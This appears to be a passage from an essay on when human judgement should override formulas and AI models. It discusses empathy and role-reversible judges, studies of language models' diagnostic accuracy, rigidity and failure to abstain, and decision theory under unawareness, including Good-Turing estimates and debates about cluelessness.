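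A week earlier, those doctors had written that Ms G could expect a reasonable quality of life. She had felt just as hopeless after losing her first leg and had recovered. Her career as an artist was at its height, and friends were keeping a daily vigil outside her door. Halpern believes that the doctors absorbed Ms G's despair and hurried to end their own distress, when they should have asked why she felt hopeless. Patients may refuse treatment, and nobody can know what Ms G would have decided a month later. But the doctors already knew enough that they should have paused. A checklist that required them to review her history might have protected her better than their feelings did.

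### Paul Bloom's case against empathy

In his 2016 book *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom made a general case against relying on affective empathy, or sharing other people's feelings. He does not object to understanding people or caring about their welfare. He argues that affective empathy works like a spotlight, drawing attention to one person and away from everyone else, and that people tend to point it at those who are near them or like them. He would prefer decision-makers to combine compassion with reasoning about costs and benefits.

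In a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, students heard an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old girl who had a fatal illness and was waiting for treatment. They could move her ahead of other children who had a stronger claim. They knew about these children but had not heard them speak. About a third of the students asked to stay objective moved Sheri up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

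A single identifiable victim can also attract more help than many anonymous ones. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007 that people who had just earned five dollars gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. But other researchers who repeated the experiment in 2023 with about a thousand people found no such difference. The effect may be smaller than the original result suggested, or depend on the circumstances.

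Empathy also tends to be weaker for outsiders. In a 2010 study by Grit Hein and colleagues, football fans watched other fans receive painful shocks and could volunteer to take some of the pain themselves. They volunteered less often for a supporter of a rival club, and brain activity associated with empathy was weaker too. Feeling for victims can also make people harsher, which may partly explain why some bail judges jailed more people, most of them not white, after hearing about one shocking crime.

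Bloom's argument weakens the claim about restraint more than the claim about information. The people a faulty model harms are often scattered and unknown to the official in charge, like the applicants whom the bank's officers wrongly turned away, so the official is unlikely to empathize with them. The curiosity about a patient's point of view that Halpern describes is largely the kind of empathy that Bloom accepts. But they disagree about whether a doctor can show enough interest to win a patient's confidence without feeling something herself.

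### A judge who could be in your place

The claim that people are owed a human judge does not depend on whether empathy makes decisions better. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be liable to be judged. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day be a defendant herself, with other citizens deciding her fate. She therefore judges with the thought "there but for the grace of god", and the verdict is an act of a community governing itself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants, since a computer cannot go to prison.

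They call this ideal role-reversibility. It requires the judge to be vulnerable to the same kind of judgement, not to feel sympathy, so a cold-hearted juror meets the requirement and a machine that perfectly imitated kindness would not. In a later essay, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) maintain that the argument would hold even if machines produced better results in every respect. They add that role-reversibility encourages mercy, which a humane legal system needs and which nobody could automate even in principle. One reason to agree is that anyone who meets a rule's fixed conditions for a lighter sentence is entitled to it, whereas mercy goes beyond what a person is entitled to.

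In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters only because it serves other ends, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For example, if the aim is to stop powerful people from imposing burdens they will never bear, it might be enough for the legislators who approve an AI judge to be subject to it themselves. Role-reversibility is also often more theoretical than real. A prosperous judge could face eviction, but she has little reason to expect it. And judges don't show mercy evenly, as the harsher bail terms for black defendants in Kentucky suggest.

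Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) make a similar claim about medicine in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, which argues against replacing human empathy in healthcare. According to The Daily Californian's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), they consider simulated empathy both impossible, because AI cannot experience emotion, and immoral, because patients in distress deserve a human response. Only the second reason is about what patients are owed, and it might hold even if a machine could feel.

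### What a formula cannot decide

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi object to machine decisions on broader grounds. They accept that human decisions are often awful, but deny that this makes machine decisions better, because machines decide in a fundamentally different way. In their view, machines cannot currently take account of emotion, morality or value judgements, which are essential to decisions about people's welfare. They cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions contain an awareness of what is valuable. On this view, a judge who feels nothing when imposing a long sentence does not fully understand what she is doing.

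Solove and Matsumi's clearest example is sentencing. An algorithm can estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime, but it can't settle how much that risk should affect his punishment. A sentence can be more or less just, but it has no correct length for an algorithm to predict. They also worry that officials will give too much weight to what the algorithm measures and neglect what is hard to quantify. So a model can leave out a value or a person's reasons, as well as a fact that would improve its predictions.

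Somebody has to decide how much the risk of reoffending should count, but a legislature could decide this once and have a formula apply its decision to everyone, instead of leaving it to the judge in each case. Solove and Matsumi's argument supports individual human decisions only if the right balance varies between cases in ways that nobody can state in advance. They think it often does. A university, for example, may want consistent admissions but also some exceptions for unusual applicants and a good mix of students. Dawes's secret test of his admissions committee is a reason for caution, because the special strengths that seemed to justify an exception turned out to be fairly common.

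Solove and Matsumi concede that emotion can make decisions worse and that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They describe an experiment that gave participants a risk score with the warnings Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires for judges, and the warnings had no significant effect on participants' decisions. Requiring a judge to approve a score would therefore not guarantee the moral judgement that Solove and Matsumi want.

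### When the AI seems kinder

Experiments comparing written replies challenge the idea that people are naturally better than AI at empathy. *In praise of empathic AI* describes a well-known study in which health professionals rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions posted on the internet forum Reddit above those of verified doctors for both quality and bedside manner. Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, describes a review of 15 such studies, in which raters who didn't know who had written each reply usually found the AI's more empathic. He blames this partly on working conditions that have made doctors robotic.

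These results show that AI can write a considerate message and that many doctors don't. They do not show that the AI obtained more information. In the Reddit study, the patients had finished writing before the doctor or the AI replied, and other people rated the replies. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found eight studies that assessed empathy or compassion, mostly with rating scales, and none that measured trust directly. A better test would have patients talk to either a doctor or an AI system, then count the relevant facts that the doctor or the AI learned.

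Kind words don't prevent harm either. The bank could send a sympathetic letter with every repossession order and still repossess the same homes. And if a defendant is owed a judge who could be in his position, a kindly worded judgment cannot make up for not having one.

### If the model missed nothing

Suppose the bank had a model that included every relevant fact and never made a wrong prediction. Loan officers would no longer need to win applicants' confidence to find out what the application form left out. The bank would still have to decide how much harm it was willing to do to a family to avoid a loss, but it could settle that in advance and apply the same rule to everyone. A defendant judged in court by an equally perfect model could still object that no fellow citizen had judged him.

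Only the claim about information is an argument from unknown unknowns, and it is a stronger reason to give people someone to talk to than to let that person make the final decision. A doctor who learns something important can add it to the record for a formula to use, if the formula has a place for it. Role-reversibility does require a human to decide, even when the formula is more accurate. If human judges would wrongly jail five more people in every hundred than the formula would, defenders of role-reversibility have to explain why those five should accept being wrongly jailed.

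## Do AI systems that read whole records still miss the unusual fact?

The formulas that Meehl and his successors tested used a short list of features, so a fact that wasn't on the list, such as a broken leg, could not affect the prediction. A language model can read a patient's whole file, including notes and letters. Some language models now match or beat doctors at diagnosing patients from written information, and the best of them fall for trick questions less often than models did in 2024. But they still sometimes ignore a decisive fact in the text or answer before asking for enough information, and they can't use a fact that nobody recorded.

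### From a form to a whole file

If the loan applicant mentions in a covering letter that her plant will close in June, a language model that reads the letter can take the closure into account, even though the bank's formula has no field for it.

The model can also use general knowledge, as Meehl's sociologist did when he heard about the broken leg, because it has learned many everyday connections from its training text. It might flag a sign of trouble that nobody at the bank has identified, such as payments from twenty lenders in one afternoon on an applicant's bank statement.

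But if the applicant mentions the closure only in conversation and the officer doesn't write it down, the language model will miss it, just as the formula would. A language model can also be out of date. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* warns that models may give wrong advice about current guidelines, drug approvals and treatments, because their knowledge usually stops at their training data. A model with access to a search engine can look up a new guideline only after somebody has published one, which may not happen in the first weeks after a distribution shift.

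### Comparisons with doctors

In April 2026 the journal *Science* published a study that included real patients from an emergency department in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one patient who had a blood clot in the lungs and improved at first, then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. A language model that had read the records suggested that the cause was the patient's history of lupus, an immune system disease that can inflame the heart, and it was right. The lupus was in the file, but a formula for patients with blood clots might well have had no field for it.

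The model was a preview version of OpenAI's o1, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and M3 Global Research reports that there were 76 emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for doctors. With 76 patients, that is a difference of about nine diagnoses, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. However, o1 dates from 2024, and developers have released much stronger models since.

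The model read only text, so it had no information about a patient's grey face unless somebody had described it. The researchers point out that clinicians also have to attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. One of them, Adam Rodman, thought the model would probably have been less impressive with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. A single fact can be hard to find among hundreds of pages.

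Two 2026 studies in *Nature* tested other systems. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*, a system called MIRA, which works inside electronic health records, diagnosed nearly 88 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 78 per cent for a panel of doctors. AMIE, a conversational system from Google, did about as well as 21 primary care doctors, and sometimes better, in 100 scenarios, each covering several visits.

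Doctors can't examine invented patients, so scenarios like these are a poor test of whether a doctor would notice something outside the record. Some tests of newer models have the same limitation. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, gave 150 synthetic cases to eight doctors and to models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Better advice doesn't necessarily make patients healthier either. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. A language model read each note as the clinician typed it and warned of possible mistakes. Epocrates reports that this led to more complete notes and sounder treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group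 and 2.0 per cent of the others, a difference chance could easily explain. Only about 200 of the 9,691 patients had a treatment failure, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

### Questions that break a familiar pattern

Language models do very well in ordinary medical examinations. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models from 2025 each correctly answered about 96 or 97 per cent of questions from Japan's national medical examination. But a model could get many such questions right by recognising a familiar pattern, and the unusual fact matters most when that pattern is misleading. Researchers have therefore written questions in which the familiar answer is wrong. The Einstellung effect is psychologists' name for the tendency to stick to a familiar method when it no longer works.

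Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such questions, called mARC-QA, for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. In one, a patient taking blood-thinning drugs has become less alert, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain and the need for a scan. This patient has no brain, because of a condition called anencephaly, so bleeding there is impossible and the right answer is to gather more information. In another, a patient's blood pressure reading is unreliable and cannot be repeated on any limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff, a device that does not exist.

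Five doctors averaged 66 per cent on the test. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 per cent, and o1 scored 48. These models date from around the end of 2024, and newer ones have caught up. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reports how later models did on the same questions. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 75 per cent, though with only five doctors in the comparison, its lead could be due to chance. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast performed about as well as the doctors.

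Kim and colleagues had published their questions online, so the later models may have been trained on some of them, which could explain part of the improvement. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of model. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of only 37 per cent on the same test, but that average covers dozens of models, many of them small.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 questions from a standard medical test and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In tests run in March and April 2025, the change lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on those 68 questions from 93 per cent to 84, o3-mini's from 96 to 79, and Llama 3.3's from 81 to 43. Bedi and colleagues argue that the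 change should have made no difference if the models had been reasoning through the medicine.

That goes too far. A candidate who chooses "None of the other answers" has to be sure that every other option is wrong, which can be harder than recognising the right one. Doctors might lose marks too, but none took the test. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini fell least. They were the only two "reasoning models" in the study, trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Most leading models now work this way, so Llama's steep drop is a poor guide to how they would perform.

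*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, with less comforting results. It contains 5,383 pairs of invented cases. The second case in each pair is nearly the same as the first, but the few facts that distinguish one disease from a similar one are different, so the correct diagnosis changes. Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 diagnosed the first case correctly in about 54. Of those 54, it wrongly repeated the diagnosis for the second case in 28, changed to another wrong diagnosis in ten, and got the second case right in only 16.

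After correctly diagnosing the first case in a pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated that diagnosis for the second 43 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 61 per cent of the time. In over a third of the GPT-5 errors that Chen and colleagues examined, the model had completely ignored the decisive symptom, the equivalent of a broken leg, even though it was in the text.

Chen and colleagues deliberately made this test hard. They selected cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely, and left in place most of the details that suggested the original one. Four experienced doctors checked 1,500 of the pairs and found 96 per cent of them sound. However, the results include no scores for doctors, who might have made the same mistakes. The weakness also seems partly fixable. When Chen and colleagues made a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, look for evidence against each possible diagnosis and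 consult lessons from earlier cases, it repeated its first diagnosis 34 per cent of the time instead of 43.

### When the model has to ask

In all these tests, someone else had already decided what the model would read. A doctor usually starts with a complaint and a few facts, then decides what to ask and which tests to order. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues tested this skill in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (July 2026). They gave 32 language models 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, a model could request information one piece at a time, then had to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

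Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 68 per cent, and the average was 56. The models obtained about 57 per cent of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26 per cent in the last, where they could have seen the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Several asked for only one or two items in that round before answering. Models that obtained more information scored higher, but this doesn't prove that asking for more would have helped the others, since a better model may both ask for more and use the answers better.

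Many models also stuck to their first diagnosis. About two-thirds of the diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round remained so in the last. The strongest models corrected much more of their early mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six.

The models' explanations would have given a reader little warning of these failures. Braitsch and colleagues assessed explanations on a scale designed for judging clinical reasoning, and 91 per cent reached the level that earlier researchers had proposed as high quality. An explanation can make sense of the facts it mentions and still be wrong because the model never requested a further fact.

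Braitsch and colleagues compare the models to inexperienced doctors, who also tend to stop looking once they have a plausible answer. But the study gives no doctors' scores for these cases, so it isn't clear how much better a specialist would have done. An earlier study by Hager and colleagues, described in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, found a related weakness in older models. Across 2,400 real patient cases, the models' performance depended on the amount and order of the information they received.

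### Knowing when not to answer

When information is missing and the model has no way to get it, the best response may be not to answer. Computer scientists call this abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any response that refrains from directly answering the question, such as by saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty or pointing out what is missing. In one example, a dog has been prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and her owner asks how much to give her but doesn't say what she weighs, so nobody could work out the dose.

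Kirichenko and colleagues collected from 20 datasets over 35,000 questions that have no proper answer, and tested 20 models on them. Some questions lacked a vital detail, some rested on a false assumption, and some concerned events after the model's training. The models recognised nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset about things nobody knows, but almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. On questions whose answers had changed since training, the models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to be worse at declining to answer.

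Training models to reason in steps made the problem worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less often, on average, than the models they were based on. They often invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer, even when their working included doubts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable, but their answers don't reflect this. Kirichenko and colleagues improved results with carefully worded instructions, but doubted that instructions would solve the underlying problem.

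These models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Later evidence is mixed. About half of the mARC-QA questions include an option to seek more information, and Shidara and colleagues found that the best models from 2025 could recognise when to choose it. But the models Braitsch and colleagues tested, some of them even newer, often stopped asking too soon. Recognising "get more information" in a list of options is probably easier than realising, without a prompt, that something is missing.

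A hospital might try to catch the model's errors by having a person review every case in which the model is unsure. This works only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose it handles 10,000 cases and reports 95 per cent confidence in all of them. It is right in 95 per cent of the 9,900 familiar cases but only 40 per cent of the 100 unfamiliar ones. Overall it is right in 9,445 cases, or about 94.5 per cent, so its stated confidence looks accurate. If the hospital reviews only cases with confidence below 90 per cent, it will review none of the unfamiliar ones, and 60 of those 100 patients will get a wrong answer.

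A model's confidence can be misleading because a missing fact, such as an applicant's secret loans from twenty lenders, usually leaves no sign in the text that would lower that confidence.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by asking it a question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree. Shidara and colleagues asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days. Agreement was generally a better guide to accuracy in newer models than in older ones. But of the 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong, Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 11 and consistently wrong on five, so asking it those five again would mostly have produced more wrong answers.

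### Beyond the record

People used to have an advantage over a formula when they knew a relevant fact that had no field on the form. That advantage is much smaller against a model that can read the whole file. If a doctor remembers that a patient has lupus, the model can read the same fact in the notes. People still have an advantage in what they can perceive, ask or find out for themselves. Klein's lieutenant felt the heat in the living room, and a loan officer can telephone the applicant's employer.

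Even this advantage may shrink. Some models can examine images, although GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 did worse on the Japanese examination's questions with pictures than on those without. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on both. AI systems have also begun to question real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients at a primary care clinic typed answers to AMIE's questions before an appointment, and their doctor received a summary and the full conversation. AMIE could therefore collect information that wasn't yet in any record. But because the conversation was typed, it couldn't hear a patient's breathing or see him wince as he sat down.

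Many of the facts a model reads are in the record because a person noticed them first. Somebody diagnosed the Boston patient's lupus and wrote it down. The system in the Kenyan clinics read what the clinician typed, so a symptom she saw but left out could not affect its advice. If she had typed that the child seemed unusually limp, the model could have combined that with the rest of the notes.

A doctor who disagrees with such a model should therefore be able to point to something she saw, heard or found out that isn't in the file, or to a fact in the file that the model missed. If she has only read the same pages and reached a different conclusion, the recent comparisons give little reason to prefer hers.

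## Can a decision rule allow for factors nobody has named?

A doctor who disagrees with a model can sometimes point to a fact it lacked, but nobody can point to a factor that hasn't been identified. Protection against such factors therefore can't come from better information about the case. Many people rely on hunches instead, though a rule may also help. Although a bank can't write a rule about a danger it has never thought of, it can estimate how often new dangers arise and limit how much it could lose to any one of them.

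### How often do surprises happen?

Meehl's sociologist had records of 750 professors, none of whom had a broken leg, so he can estimate an upper limit on how common broken legs are. If an event has probability *p* in each case, the chance that *n* independent cases contain none is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 750 cases, 3/*n* is 0.4 per cent, or one in 250. If one professor in 250 had a broken leg on a typical evening, the sociologist would have had only a 5 per cent chance of finding none, so he can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower.

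The sociologist has to think of broken legs before he can check that there were none. Alan Turing devised a method for wartime codebreaking that estimates the chance of seeing something new without anyone having to name it first. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a bank has recorded the causes of 200 defaults. Ninety borrowers lost their jobs, 60 fell ill, 30 divorced and 12 had a business that failed. The other eight defaults each had a cause that appears only once in the records. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next default will have a cause the bank has never recorded is the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the number of defaults, which is 8/200, or 4 per cent.

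To see why, we can remove each default from the records in turn and check whether its cause appears among the other 199. It does when the borrower lost a job or fell ill, but not in the eight unusual cases, so eight of the 200 defaults would each have been a surprise if it had come last.

The bank has estimated how often it will meet causes it cannot name. It could also recalculate the figure every month, and a sudden rise would be a reason to look for a change in the world. But somebody has to recognise each new cause after it occurs. If a clerk records the borrower who used twenty lenders as another case of job loss, the estimate will be too low.

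Both methods assume that the next case comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones. In the loan example, a long record of ordinary years before the pension fund collapsed would have given the bank a low estimate of the risk and false confidence. The methods also need many cases. To be 95 per cent sure that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 per cent, an organisation needs about 300 years without one.

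Neither method measures harm. The bank's 4 per cent covers both causes that would cost it £500 and causes that would ruin it, and for a high-stakes decision the size of the loss may matter more than the frequency.

### Why decision theory needs a list

The standard way to include harm is to calculate expected utility. A decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of an action, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical book about possibilities that people have failed to consider, Steele and Stefánsson use a simplified episode from Australian history to show what can go wrong. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and is thinking of releasing a moth that she is 90 per cent sure will eat it.

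Suppose she values getting rid of the cactus at 100, wasting money on a moth that ignores it at −10, and carrying on as before at 0. Releasing the moth has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−10) = 89, so she should release it. But the calculation gives no weight to the possibility that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself, because she has never considered it.

In fact the moth destroyed the cactus in the 1920s and did no such damage. Australia was less lucky with the cane toad. It introduced the toad in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar cane, and the toad became a serious pest.

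The conservationist's oversight is a case of unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account without gathering evidence or thinking further. By this definition, she can be unaware of a familiar danger that has slipped her mind as well as an idea beyond the science of her time. A checklist or a conversation with a colleague can help only with the forgotten danger.

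She could add "something else" to her list. Suppose she gives it a probability of 5 per cent, perhaps because about one in twenty earlier projects had a result of a kind nobody had seen before. She still has to decide how bad it would be. If she gives it a utility of −1,000, releasing the moth has an expected utility of 0.95 × 89 − 50, or about 35, and she should go ahead. At −2,000, the expected utility is about −15, and she shouldn't. Past surprises can help her choose the probability, but they are a poor guide to the worst thing that could happen.

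### When the list grows

Suppose a botanist now tells the conservationist that the moth could become a pest. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for fitting a new possibility into existing beliefs. The rule, called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities the same. The conservationist had thought the moth nine times as likely to eat the cactus as to ignore it. If she gives the new possibility 20 per cent, she divides the remaining 80 per cent in the same ratio, with 72 per cent for eating the cactus and 8 per cent for ignoring it.

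If a new pest is valued at −1,000, the expected utility of releasing the moth is now 72 − 0.8 − 200, or about −129. Under this rule she should release the moth only if the chance that it becomes a pest is below about 8 per cent, but the rule does not provide a way to determine that chance.

Reverse Bayesianism may also preserve too much. The conservationist has just learned that she overlooked something as basic as what else the moth eats. That could be a reason to doubt her nine-to-one odds too, since they came from the same understanding of moths. Steele and Stefánsson offer counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism and accept that a new possibility can change someone's beliefs radically and unpredictably.

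Steele and Stefánsson think people can still prepare for such discoveries. The conservationist can expect to hear about some new possibility, though she cannot predict which one, because predicting it would require already being aware of it. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, whose supporters admit that nobody can foresee all its effects. Under one principle they discuss, Awareness Reflection, people should bring their current beliefs into line with the beliefs they expect to have once they are aware of more.

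Suppose that three of the last 20 species introduced to control pests became pests themselves, each for a reason nobody had foreseen. The conservationist can use 15 per cent as her estimate for the moth and decide against releasing it because that exceeds the 8 per cent limit, without knowing how it might go wrong. A written rule could do the same. But the estimate is only as reliable as the comparison between this moth and those 20 species, and there may be nothing to compare a completely new technology with.

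The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that people can infer from their past surprises, and from seeing what others overlook, that they are probably missing something now. They can't say what it is, but they can reasonably adopt a rule of thumb, such as avoiding options prone to unpleasant surprises. This gives some support to the precautionary principle, which advises against actions that might do serious harm even when the evidence of that harm is incomplete.

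In practice, people often take precaution to mean choosing what is familiar. Steele and Stefánsson describe Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when coal was Europe's most common source of energy and some people thought Iceland could import it instead. A preference for the familiar option would have favoured coal, and few people knew then that burning it could warm the climate. The decision to build the plant was arguably right, although the people who made it did not know one of the best reasons for it.

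### Are some consequences too remote to compare?

The conservationist at least knows which island or valley she is worried about. Some people want to judge actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, however distant in space or time, an outlook that philosophers call impartial altruism. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that we are unaware of so much about such effects that we cannot compare any two actions on this basis. The argument has three premises:

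1. Preferring one action to another on impartial grounds is justified only if we can expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would judge it better.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect this idealised judgement to favour either action, or to call them equal.
3. Our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions, at least partly because many consequences have not occurred to us.

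Numbers help illustrate the second premise. Suppose a bank expects to make between £50 and £90 more by granting a loan than by refusing it, depending on how it fills in the details it is unsure of. It should grant the loan, even though it cannot name an exact figure. Now suppose a policy affecting the distant future comes out anywhere between 40 units worse than doing nothing and 100 units better, depending on how one fills in the gaps, and there is no good reason to prefer any way of filling them in. DiGiovanni holds that the policy is then neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as doing nothing. An extra benefit of five units wouldn't change this, because the range would still run from −35 to 105.

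DiGiovanni argues that an intuition in favour of the policy is one more piece of evidence to weigh, whereas many people would say it is enough to break the tie. He adds that the intuition may reflect something other than the truth, such as which possibilities people find interesting. He would trust intuition where people understand how their actions produce results and have often succeeded in similar situations. Those requirements resemble Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expert intuition, and nobody meets them for the distant future. People have also discovered many considerations that reversed earlier conclusions about how to do good. For instance, early warnings about dangerous AI may have encouraged some people to build it.

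His argument still leaves us with reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, and with ordinary goals whose results we can foresee. A loan officer, for example, is trying to predict whether an applicant will repay, not to add up the loan's effects on the whole future.

### Replies to the argument

DiGiovanni objects to the natural reply that the consequences we are unaware of are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out. DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. When we discover a new harm, for example, we should change our view of what else we may be missing, and that upsets any exact balance. A reader who commented on *Cluelessness* answered that if we learn from a discovery which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them and carry on. This is sensible once we have made a discovery and its lesson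 is clear, but it is less useful beforehand, or when one discovery suggests that we have been too optimistic and the next suggests the reverse.

Richard Ngo, another critic, points out that people face the same difficulties in ordinary decisions and still choose sensibly, even though they have no precise model of what will follow and are unaware of some possibilities. DiGiovanni thinks the difference is one of degree, and that we can no longer compare actions when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the gaps. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but nobody can measure how close a particular decision is to it. Some important decisions, such as whether to release a new species, may be near it.

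In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, published the results of a competition for critiques. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays. The three judges, including DiGiovanni, wrote that none had significantly changed their minds.

The winner was Thornley (2026), who argues in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* that some actions are worse than an available alternative even if we have no idea how likely anything is. Suppose you can choose between £40 for certain, a bet that pays £100 if some claim is true, and a bet that pays £100 if it is false. If you have no idea how likely the claim is, neither bet is clearly better than the £40, since either might have almost no chance of paying. But if you toss a fair coin to choose between the bets,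 you have an even chance of £100 whether or not the claim is true. That is worth £50 on average, which is more than £40 however likely the claim is.

If this reasoning is right, some pairs of actions can be compared even under deep ignorance. The reasoning is much harder to apply outside a game. Thornley suggested a practical test for ruling out real actions, such as giving a particular sum to charity, but in the comments below the essay he seems to accept that the test fails. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that surviving this kind of elimination is a strong reason to choose an action, because an action can look best on one estimate and terrible on another.

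Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, thinks it is a mistake to treat comparability as all or nothing. Under DiGiovanni's standard, two actions are incomparable if even one estimate ranks them differently from a thousand others. Vinding suggests measuring how strongly the estimates favour one action. One formula he considers divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of half their widths. If one action's range is 0 to 100 and the other's is −20 to 40, the result is (50 − 10)/(50 + 30) = 0.5. A result of 1 or more means that the ranges don't overlap, except perhaps at a shared endpoint. This avoids an abrupt change from a clear answer to none, but the result depends on where each range ends, and Clifton thinks those boundaries are hopelessly vague in practice. If the first action's worst case were −100 instead of 0, its midpoint would fall to 0 and the formula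 would favour the other action.

Another response is to set aside the effects we can't assess and decide based on the rest. Doctors do this whenever they treat a patient without considering what her great-grandchildren will do. It is harder to apply as a general principle because we must decide which effects to set aside, and the competition's judges disagreed with some details of the essay defending it. In *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Crisford (2026) gives an even simpler response, which is that if the argument from unawareness is right, we have no good reason to choose any action over another, so we may as well assume it is wrong. Crisford acknowledges DiGiovanni's answer that honesty and compassion could guide us instead.

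In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) questions whether unawareness is always a lack of information. Sometimes a person has all the relevant facts but has never put them together, so hearing a new argument is like receiving the result of a calculation she hadn't done. More thinking, or a computer search through combinations of known facts, might then reveal what was missing. This probably describes the conservationist, who knew that insects eat plants, but it doesn't apply to a danger that depends on a fact nobody has discovered.

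These replies weaken the claim that we can never compare remote consequences, but none of them shows that intuition is a reliable guide to those consequences. This is a problem for people who want human judgement to protect us in the most momentous decisions. A person who overrules a model because of effects she can't describe, on a scale she has never experienced, has the least reason to trust her intuition. People who rely on the model are ignorant of those effects too.

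### Is intuition a model too?

People who distrust models sometimes conclude that they should stop calculating when so much is unknown. The usual objection is that any other way of deciding is also a model. Someone who keeps his money in a savings account because nobody understands the stock market is betting that inflation will do less damage than a crash, whether or not he has thought about inflation. DiGiovanni similarly argues that to justify following a rule of thumb, we need some reason to think it tends to lead to better results.

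The objection shows that a hunch can also miss factors, but not that hunches and formulas miss the same ones. A loan officer's hunch draws on a lifetime of experience outside banking, and may reflect an applicant's voice or something the officer read in the newspaper. But anyone can check a formula's list of features for gaps, as the researchers did with the asthma rule, and nobody can do the same for a hunch. Calling both models is therefore a reason to test both, but gives us little basis for choosing between them.

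### Google Flu Trends and the latest figure

One way to reduce the damage from missing factors is to use a rule that makes fewer assumptions. The best-known argument for this approach is based on Google Flu Trends. American health officials publish the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but a week or two late. In 2008 Google began estimating the current share from people's searches. Its engineers had compared 50 million common searches with past flu figures and kept the 45 that together fitted best.

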